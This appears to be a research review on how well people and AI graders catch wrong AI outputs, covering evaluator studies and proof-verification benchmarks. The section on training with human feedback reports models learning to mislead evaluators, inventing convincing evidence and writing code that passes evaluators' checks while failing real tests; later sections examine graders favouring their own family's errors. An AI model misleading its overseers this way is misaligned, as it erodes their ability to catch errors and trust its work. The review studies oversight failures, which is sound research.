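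The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. For a trivia question, it was the probability that the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. The first 122 participants read the explanations that the models write by default, with these results:

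| Questions and model | AUC of people's estimates | AUC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Under the equal-spread model, d′ was about 0.3 for the participants and about 1 for the AI models' confidence. Steyvers, whose study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, calls this difference the discrimination gap (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers chose questions on which the model's confidence varied widely, so the gap could be larger or smaller on an ordinary set of questions.

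The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The experiment therefore measures what people can learn from the wording of an explanation, and provides little evidence about overseers who know the subject. People who rated their expertise highly did not do clearly better, but self-rating is a weak test of expertise.

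In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of three lengths and with three levels of stated confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, and the shortest contained only a statement of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest ones. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the stated confidence regardless of how confident the model was, which added noise.

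Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than they were with the default explanations. Their own answers didn't improve, however, because a person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

### Training on human feedback

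The explanations in that study came from models that had already been trained. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training can make wrong answers harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people rating a model's outputs. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. If confident arguments easily persuade people, the model may learn to argue confidently whether or not it is right.

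For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Each question about a passage had two possible answers, and the model picked one and argued for it. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, so most people could only have skimmed them. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

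For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The gold labels came from about 34 prepared tests per problem. Neither the students nor the readers knew whether the outputs they judged came from before or after training.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
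| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false-acceptance rate rose by 24.1 points in the first reading version and 18.3 points in programming, while the models' answers became barely more accurate. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

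The figures suggest that the evaluators got worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and didn't just become more lenient. If all the answers had simply looked better after training, the evaluators would have accepted more correct answers along with more wrong ones. Changes in the approval and error rates can be used to check this, because accepting one more correct answer raises approval and lowers error, while accepting one more wrong answer raises both. Approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 in programming. If about half the reading answers were correct throughout, acceptance of correct answers fell by about 10 points with the task-specific reward model and rose by only about 2 with the general one. In programming it hardly changed.

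Lack of effort doesn't explain the change either. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote denser code that often passed every test the students thought of, even when it failed more of the prepared ones. This is as expected, because the model was rewarded in training for passing the two easiest prepared tests. The researchers chose that reward to imitate human checking, so no person rated programs during training.

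### What later work changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training code. It cut the stories off so early that roughly 87% of the questions no longer had enough text to answer them, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward model never saw the story at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to write convincing answers but not to answer correctly.

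Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the training no longer raised the reward at the expense of accuracy. The original effect seems to depend on details of the set-up. They tested only this version and didn't repeat the human study. Some programming problems were also cut off, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

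Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that cutting off inputs is common in training, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second point reasonably describes a rushed rater, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction.

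The criticism concerns how the model came to write misleading answers, so it doesn't change how people judged them. False-acceptance rates for two models of similar accuracy differed by more than 18 points on all three versions, so an overseer's error rate measured on one model can be badly wrong for another. The study is much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect.

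*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some support to the broader concern, showing that evaluators' satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses after it was trained on feedback, a much higher share than before. In a test involving an online marketplace, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more common. The study did not measure how often evaluators accepted wrong answers or how well they could tell them from correct ones.

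### Greek teachers and the AI label

Overseers may also treat the same work differently depending on who they think produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this in an online survey of 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, a checklist showing which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grader had. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

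The proposed mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The table shows how far teachers' marks were from the fair mark on average. The estimates in the last column adjust for differences between the teachers, so they don't exactly equal the difference between the averages.

| Proposed mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI | Effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
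|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The AI label increased the remaining error by about 22% for harsh marks. The study found no clear effect for lenient marks, but the interval is wide and includes increases larger than the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two versions in a joint analysis, though the separate intervals overlap considerably. Monash University announced the results as *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans, even when it's wrong*, which is too broad because the announcement covers only the harsh marks.

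The proposed explanation is less convincing than the effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent, but they also report that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may partly have been justifying the marks.

A label effect also doesn't measure how well teachers tell correct marks from wrong ones. Suppose the AI label raises the share of wrong marks that teachers accept from 23% to 33%. If the share of correct marks they accept also rises, from 77% to 85%, d′ stays at about 1.5, and the label has only made them more lenient. If they still accept 77% of correct marks, d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and they have become worse at telling the two apart. The Greek experiment had no correct marks, so it can't distinguish these cases. Adding versions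 in which the fair mark was 5 would have made that possible.

The checklist further limits the conclusions because it let teachers work out the fair mark by counting. The experiment therefore tested their willingness to overrule a mark more than their ability to spot a mistake. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge this but still infer that teachers who let visible errors stand would be even less likely to notice subtle ones. That is possible, but a teacher who defers on a mark may still read a suspicious explanation carefully.

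### Experts checking an AI grader

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) included both correct and wrong AI outputs. EduPanel is an AI grader that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round, they saw each AI score with the reasons for it, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could change their own rating.

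The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. Removing cases without a clear answer left 26 planted errors to compare with 80 scores within a point of the gold label. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors.

Counting agreement of 1 or 2 as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores. Their false-acceptance rate was therefore 56% and their false-rejection rate 10%, which gives

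d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.56) = 1.28 − 0.15 ≈ 1.1

The corresponding c is about −0.7, a clear bias toward acceptance. Part of that bias comes from counting a neutral 3 as acceptance. The AUC, which uses the whole agreement scale, was 0.77, and this also corresponds to a d′ of about 1.

The experts caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four points, where the AI's answer was at the opposite end of the scale from the correct one. With the same 10% false-rejection rate, d′ rises from about 0.7 to 1.1 and then 1.4.

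The gold labels are a weakness because one researcher set them after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, and the experts agreed only moderately on the videos. Dong and colleagues recalculated the AUC with four other ways of setting the labels, including simple averages of the experts' first ratings, and it barely changed. The comparison also left out six naturally occurring AI errors of more than a point, so it doesn't show how well the experts would catch the AI's own mistakes.

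The AI sometimes identified errors that its overseers missed. In one case, it pointed out that a video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had rated the explanation as essentially correct, so a gold label based only on their ratings would have been wrong. One expert commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

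The experts changed their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those with a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often notice a bad score without revising their own rating. But someone who gave a video 4 and disagrees with an AI score of 1 should normally keep the 4. The harmful response would be to move toward the planted score, and only 17% of the revisions in cases with a planted error did so, or roughly 11 of 312 judgements. However, the experts failed to reject more than half of the planted errors.

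Rating the videos first probably protected the experts, because their own judgement stood unless they changed it. When a person reviews an AI's finished work, doing nothing usually means accepting it, so noticing a fault helps only if the person also rejects or repairs the work.

The teachers in Greece were closer to this position, since they started from a proposed mark. Some may have noticed that 5 was too generous but not wanted to give a student 2 out of 10. The average gap from the fair mark was larger for lenient marks than for harsh ones under both labels. The gap can't show whether a teacher missed the error or saw it and chose to be kind.

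Acting on an error is even harder in programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills work with a coding agent, an AI model that edits the program directly. Each person had six tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that the supplied tests revealed, and in two it had a silent fault that those tests missed. The researchers told participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee that the code was right. The gold labels were known because the researchers had planted the faults.

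Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. Some people saw evidence of a fault and misread it, so the remaining 61% isn't purely a false-acceptance rate. Confidence predicted success poorly. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their rating of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other, this rating averaged 0.93 points higher for the fault they fixed.

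*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) separately measures how often people correctly judge an answer as right or wrong and how often their feedback on a wrong answer leads the model to correct it. Having both scores would show where oversight fails. An overseer could notice that a proof fails but misidentify the faulty step, and so score well on the first measure but badly on the second.

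### How time and knowledge affect the results

A three-minute limit for a long passage simulates fairly well the conditions of a hurried rater whose verdicts will train a model. The false-acceptance rates in the reading task shouldn't be applied to a mathematician refereeing a proof, because the time limit simulates that work poorly.

When people choose their own pace, it is hard to tell whether spending more time helps them catch and fix faults. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Longer checking may have helped, but repairing the fault also takes time. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign time limits at random and record when each person first reports a problem.

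*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a new display for reviewing an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In the researchers' earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

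Overseers' knowledge is easier to vary in principle, but few of these experiments included a wide enough range of it. In the coding study, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the advanced group may have been better at repairing faults as well as noticing them. How often people used AI agents made no clear difference. A stronger test would give the same cases to overseers of known ability, as studies comparing radiologists by experience do.

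### Choosing how often the AI is wrong

Lay participants can still provide useful evidence when they can solve the task themselves. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used short reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or a wrong one. In one of the three experiments, which included 359 of the 1,372 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a strong bias toward acceptance. This d′ is only a rough measure of how well participants checked the advice, since some who "followed" correct advice may have reached the answer on their own.

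Because the researchers controlled when the chatbot was wrong, they could measure the effects of correct and wrong advice separately. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that correct advice raised people's accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 15. If these effects stayed constant, using the chatbot would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than about 38% of the time. People can therefore do better overall with an AI model even if they are poor at noticing its mistakes.

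Some experiments use an AI model that is nearly always wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes one in which people answered 27% of questions correctly on their own and 9% with the AI. The researchers chose a bad model so that people couldn't sensibly delegate to it. This is a strong test of overreliance, but the AI gives too few correct answers to show much about how often people reject correct answers.

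The experiments differ widely in how often the AI output was wrong, which determines what they can measure:

| Experiment | Overseers | Wrong outputs | Evidence on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Lay people | 37–50% | AUC of about 0.6 |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Experienced readers, 3 minutes | About half | Fell after training, by inference |
| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers | All | None |
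| Dong and colleagues | People with teaching experience | 26 of 106 | d′ of about 1.1 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers | Four tasks in six | Share of faults fixed |

These frequencies can also change how people behave. After the first three coding tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent faults fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may explain some of the rise. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, instant feedback and a small payment for correct answers raised the rejection rate for wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Such a rise means people have become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice only if their rejection rate for correct advice doesn't rise just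 as much.

Errors are usually rarer in ordinary work than in these experiments, and nobody reveals the right answer a few minutes later. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. If rarer errors make people more lenient, as in the fake-ID experiment, these studies underestimate how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary work. They could also overestimate it, since a programmer who will have to maintain the code has more reason to read it than a volunteer in a laboratory.

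## Benchmarks of AI graders against expert labels

Researchers can also test AI graders on errors that AI models made without being prompted to. They usually collect the models' answers, have experts label each one, and score the graders separately on correct and wrong answers.

Mathematical proofs suit this design. Experts usually agree on whether a proof is valid, at least more than on whether an essay is good, but a computer can't grade an ordinary written proof by matching it against an answer key.

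### How researchers build the benchmarks

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes 888 AI-written proofs for problems from university exams, doctoral qualifying exams, contests and textbooks. A small model judged each candidate proof several times, and the researchers kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. Experts with doctoral-level training then read every proof to the end. They recorded the first error that broke the argument and any earlier slips that a small correction would fix.

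One of the proofs is meant to show that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. It correctly shows that any shortest curve must have constant curvature and so must be a circle. But it never shows that a shortest curve exists, and without that step the conclusion doesn't follow. The experts marked this omission as the fatal error. They also noted a harmless confusion about the sign of the curvature four steps earlier.

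In *HARD2VERIFY*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 52 annotators label every step of 200 AI solutions to recent olympiad problems. Marking a solution took 90 minutes on average, before three rounds of review. A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier wrong step, even when its own logic was sound. Wrong steps therefore come in runs, and the benchmark's 780 wrong steps provide much less evidence than 780 separate errors would.

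QEDBench, the collection of about 1,300 university proofs described earlier, gives AI graders a marking scheme for each problem. An AI model drafted the schemes, and the human experts revised them to match their own standards.

### Balanced accuracy and balanced F1

Benchmarks of this kind usually combine two rates into one score. Let a be the share of correct proofs that a grader accepts and r the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. Then

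balanced accuracy = (a + r)/2

balanced F1 = 2ar/(a + r)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is closer to the lower one. It differs from ordinary F1, which depends on how many of the proofs are correct. Here are four invented graders:

| Grader | Correct accepted | Flawed rejected | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 75 | 72 |
| Strict | 60% | 90% | 75 | 72 |
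| Neutral | 75% | 75% | 75 | 75 |
| Accepts 98% of proofs at random | 98% | 2% | 50 | 4 |

Neither score distinguishes the lenient grader from the strict one, although the lenient grader accepts four times as many flawed proofs. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show that the last grader accepts nearly everything. Balanced F1 is lower for that grader, but a low balanced F1 can result from either poor discrimination or a threshold skewed toward accepting or rejecting.

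Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing on both measures. A coin toss does score 50, but a grader with a balanced F1 below 50 isn't necessarily worse than chance. GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, accepted 98.2% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify and rejected only 14.1% of the wrong ones. Its balanced F1 was 25, but its d′ was about 1.0, compared with 0 for random guessing. Its verdicts therefore carried some information, though its threshold for accepting a step was far too lenient. The weakest graders in the benchmark generally failed by accepting nearly every step.

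### Similar discrimination, different thresholds

The results from AdvancedMathBench look different when discrimination and threshold are separated. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates using the equal-spread model.

| AI grader | Correct accepted | Flawed rejected | Balanced F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
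| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 68.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 1.5 | −1.1 |

GPT-5.5 scores far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on balanced F1, but the two have about the same d′. The F1 gap arises because Opus 4.8 accepts answers much more readily. Of the six graders, only GPT-5.2 clearly discriminates worse than the others. This comparison assumes that grader scores are equally spread for correct and incorrect answers, and d′ can shift with the threshold when they aren't. Running each grader at several thresholds would show whether the comparison holds. Until then, the balanced F1 ranking is mostly evidence of which graders had a sensible threshold under these instructions.

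Lenient graders also score worse against these gold labels because Kong and colleagues treat a proof as correct only if the experts found neither a fatal error nor a fixable slip. GPT-5.5's 112 false acceptances include 11 proofs whose main fault was citing the wrong earlier step or lemma, and few mathematicians would reject a proof for that. The largest group, 51 proofs, contained a logical leap, meaning an important claim without an adequate argument. Another 15 had calculation errors, and 14 were incomplete.

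GPT-5.5 also wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about routine omissions, equivalent formulations and unimportant choices of notation. On 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems, it accepted 53% of the valid ones, while Opus 4.8 accepted 96%. Graders were instructed to judge conservatively whenever a step was plausible but not fully justified, which probably contributed to GPT-5.5's strictness.

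On the doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models wrote proofs with how well they judged them. Models that wrote better proofs judged flawed proofs more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to do worse on valid ones (−0.49). Some of their advantage on flawed proofs may therefore come from stricter grading rather than a better ability to tell valid proofs from flawed ones.

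Training can improve discrimination itself. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the small model that had helped to select the proofs, on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. Its reward depended on whether its reasons matched the experts', as well as on its verdicts. They tested it on 94 proofs that they had kept out of the training:

| Grader | Correct accepted | Flawed rejected | d′ |
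|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.8 |
| After training | 81.4% | 77.0% | 1.6 |
| After training, eight checks that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 63.2% | 80.0% | 1.2 |

These estimates are rough because there are so few proofs. The trained grader's usual set-up includes a reference solution, which may have given it an advantage over GPT-5.5. Even so, the trained grader became more accurate on both correct and flawed proofs, which a change of threshold alone could not achieve.

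### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A grader can reject a flawed proof because of an imaginary fault and still get full marks for its verdict. To measure this, Kong and colleagues had another AI model compare each grader's reasons with the experts' notes. Its assessments matched human experts' 96.7% of the time. On flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 73.3 for its verdicts alone and 55.1 when its reasons also counted.

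GPT-5.5's score of 55.1 includes partial credit, so it doesn't show what share of flawed proofs the model rejected for the right reason. A rejection earns 1 point if it matches the experts' notes fully, 0.75 if it finds the main error but misses smaller ones or adds minor false complaints, and 0.5 if its reasons are largely wrong. GPT-5.5's rejections earned about 0.75 points on average. Nearly all of them could have earned 0.75, or half could have earned 1 and half 0.5. GPT-5.5 could therefore have rejected anywhere from 37% to 73% of the flawed proofs for roughly the right reason.

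Hard2Verify's published rates imply that 158 of its 200 solutions were flawed. GPT-5, judging step by step, marked at least one step as wrong in 148 of them, but the first step it marked was the experts' first wrong step in only 107. In the other 41, it either missed the first error and marked a later step, or marked an earlier step that the experts had accepted. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked at least one step as wrong in 143 of the flawed solutions and found the first error in 81.

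A grader that rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason does no immediate harm if the system discards rejected proofs, although its correct verdict may have been luck. If a model instead revises the proof based on the grader's comments, it will try to repair a sound step and leave the real error in place.

### Credit for "proofs" of false statements

On QEDBench, the seven AI graders' false-acceptance rates ranged from 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro to 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. The bias varied by field. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 above the experts' in combinatorics, while Grok 4's averaged 0.15 below them in complex analysis. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this strictness to standard calculations in which experts accept unstated steps but AI graders require them to be written out. A grader's overall false-acceptance rate may therefore be a poor guide to its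 performance in a particular field.

Some of the problems were unintentionally faulty. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement, and several models produced one by claiming, for example, that every ideal in the ring of polynomials in two variables has a single generator. (An ideal is a subset closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring.) That claim is false because the polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that needs two generators. The experts gave these proofs 0, but nearly all the leading AI graders gave them 0.9, which counts as a pass.

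Another problem asked for a proof that two conditions were equivalent to a graph having a unique minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all its points. The statement is false because one of the conditions isn't necessary. When a model pointed this out and gave a valid counterexample, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the mathematics but gave the answer 0.75, below the pass mark, for not proving what the question asked. The graders seem to have assumed the statement was true. Their marking schemes may have encouraged this, since a scheme for proving a false statement would presumably describe what the "proof" should contain.

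In other cases the grader identified the fault and still gave credit. Some models timed out and returned only the problem followed by an error message. GPT-5.2 Pro identified these answers as containing no mathematics, but gave them 0.25 or 0.5 for restating the problem. These marks don't affect the false-acceptance rate, which counts only marks of 0.9 or more, but they would matter if they were used as training rewards. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that graders often described a serious flaw and then passed the proof. Better error detection wouldn't help with these proofs, because the graders found the flaws but erred in assigning the mark.

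### High accuracy when correct proofs are rare

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wanted to use GPT-5 to mark attempts at two of the hardest problems from the 2025 US olympiad. A weaker model had written 24 proofs for each problem. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven.

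The grader's accuracy was 41 out of 48, or 85.4% (the paper reports 87.2%), but every proof it accepted was wrong. Even if one proof in 100 had been correct, the grader would have had to accept fewer than about 1% of the incorrect proofs for most of its accepted proofs to be right. A test of 48 proofs on two problems is too small to show that a grader is anywhere near that good.

Taking the majority of five verdicts on each proof did not solve the problem. If each verdict had independently had a 14.6% chance of being wrong, the majority would have accepted only about one of the 48. Evidently, some of the proofs repeatedly misled GPT-5 in the same way.

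A grader with a low false-acceptance rate can have the same problem. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) asked AI models to prove lemmas, or small supporting results, from new research papers. In the first round, in September 2025, each model also graded its own proofs. GPT-5 accepted 12.3% of its attempts at about 240 lemmas. Experts reviewed only 44 of the accepted proofs across three models, and confirmed 83% of those from GPT-5, 80% from DeepSeek-R1 and 67% from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

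GPT-5 therefore accepted about 30 proofs, of which perhaps five were wrong. If it rejected few correct proofs, more than 200 of its attempts were wrong and its false-acceptance rate was only 2% or 3%. About one in six accepted proofs was still wrong, because so few attempts were correct. The experts didn't review rejected proofs in this round, so the number of correct proofs GPT-5 rejected is unknown.

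An easier check in the same study gave much better results. Some lemmas depend on definitions elsewhere in the paper, so the researchers checked whether each extracted statement was complete. GPT-5 reviewed 254 statements that Gemini 2.5 Pro had extracted and passed as complete. Human reviewers judged 54 of them incomplete, so these were near-misses that Gemini had accepted. GPT-5 rejected all 54, along with 17 of the 200 complete ones.

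### Reference solutions and instructions

A reference solution might be expected to help, because comparing a proof with a correct one is easier than checking it from scratch. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this with two open models by adding a marking scheme based on a correct solution. They used two sets of competition proofs:

| Set and grader | Share of accepted proofs that were correct, without → with scheme | Correct proofs accepted, without → with scheme |
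|---|---|---|
| First set, Qwen3-30B (smaller) | 39% → 61% | 91% → 85% |
| First set, GPT-OSS-120B (larger) | 74% → 80% | 79% → 80% |
| Second set, Qwen3-30B | 23% → 24% | 100% → 100% |
| Second set, GPT-OSS-120B | 46% → 44% | 99% → 100% |

On the first set, the scheme helped the smaller model much more, which closed much of the gap between the two. A cheap grader with a good reference may therefore be a reasonable substitute for an expensive one on some tasks. On the second set, where correct proofs were scarcer and came from stronger models, the scheme made almost no difference. GPT-5 also still graded the 48 olympiad proofs poorly when given a reference solution.

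The scheme was most useful on problems with a numerical answer, where it contained the answer. Among the solutions the smaller model accepted, the share with the right answer rose from 60% to 92%, because the model could compare each solution's answer with the one in the scheme. Proofs have no single line to compare, and a valid proof may take a different route from the reference, while an invalid one may follow the same route but skip an essential step.

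On the second set, the wording of the instructions had a larger effect than the scheme. When asked only to review the solution, the smaller model accepted about 4.5 wrong proofs for every correct proof in the set. When told to mark like a strict olympiad examiner and accept only fully justified steps, it accepted about 0.6, but it also rejected 13% of the correct proofs, up from almost none.

This seems to conflict with QEDBench, where a stricter marking scheme lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's false-acceptance rate only from 38.0% to 34.4%. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that instructions have little influence on a grader's standards. But their stricter scheme mainly penalised the use of theorems beyond the course, which doesn't make a logical gap easier to see. Requiring the proof to justify every step targets such gaps directly. The choice of model may matter too, so their conclusion is probably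 too general.

### Whether models accept their own errors more often

An AI model that checks its own work may share the misconception that caused an error. This is difficult to test because some models make errors that are hard for any grader to catch. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of wrong steps when it judged its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may just be harder to catch.

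An invented example shows how to separate the two effects. These are the shares of wrong answers that two graders accept:

| | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A as grader | 60% | 30% |
| Model B as grader | 50% | 30% |

Model A accepts its own errors 30 points more often than model B's, but B also accepts A's errors 20 points more often than its own. Most of A's gap is therefore because A's errors are harder to catch. Any tendency to accept one's own errors widens A's gap and narrows B's. If this tendency is equally strong in both models, it raises acceptance by half the 10-point difference between the gaps, or 5 points.

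A mixed-effects model makes the same correction for many graders and answers together. It has separate terms for how lenient each grader is, how convincing each answer is to graders in general, and whether the grader and the author match. The last term estimates self-preference after adjusting for the other two.

Gonzalez and colleagues fitted such a model to the QEDBench marks, adding the experts' mark as a term, to test whether graders favoured models from their own family, as when one Claude model judges another. On the scale from 0 to 1, the effect was +0.033 for Gemini and between −0.014 and −0.002 for the Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families. They call these effects negligible, and the effects are small compared with the graders' general leniency.

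However, the statistical model averages over correct and flawed proofs, and only the flawed ones can show whether graders overlook their own family's errors. The experts failed about a third of the proofs. If Gemini added 0.1 to the scores of its own family's flawed proofs and nothing to the correct ones, the average effect would be about 0.033. The grader and the AI that wrote the proof were also often different versions from the same family, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI would grade its own proof. A direct test would fit the statistical model only to wrong answers and use whether the grader accepted them as the outcome.

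### Errors in the labels and shortcuts in the data

Even doctoral-level experts don't always mark consistently. One QEDBench problem asked for a symmetric Venn diagram of convex polygons, which is known to be impossible in many cases. An expert gave one model's solution 0.75 despite calling it wrong. Another solution got 0.5 because the problem was so hard, although the expert wrote that it should not count as a proof. Both marks are below the pass mark, so they have little effect on the false-acceptance rates, but they make comparisons of average marks less reliable.

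Label errors matter more as graders improve. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that human markers were 90.4% accurate on the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of labelled AI proofs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the labels 87.7% of the time. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the markers', its true accuracy would be about 97%, but it would be lower if the model shares some of their mistakes. Both cases are consistent with the same agreement rate, so the benchmark is of little use for comparing strong graders.

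Experts who work with AI help may also miss errors that the AI misses, in which case a flawed proof gets the wrong gold label. The annotators for AdvancedMathBench saw AI-written assessments of each proof but were told not to trust them, and those for Hard2Verify could consult AI models.

Graders can also score well without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule for the Open Proof Corpus that marks a proof correct only if the proof contains a row of three hyphens and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was 65.1% accurate, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. It works because AI models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used hyphens to separate sections. A simple classifier that used only a numerical summary of each text reached 75.3%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 70.6%. Including equal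 numbers of correct and wrong proofs for each problem and each author removes these cues.

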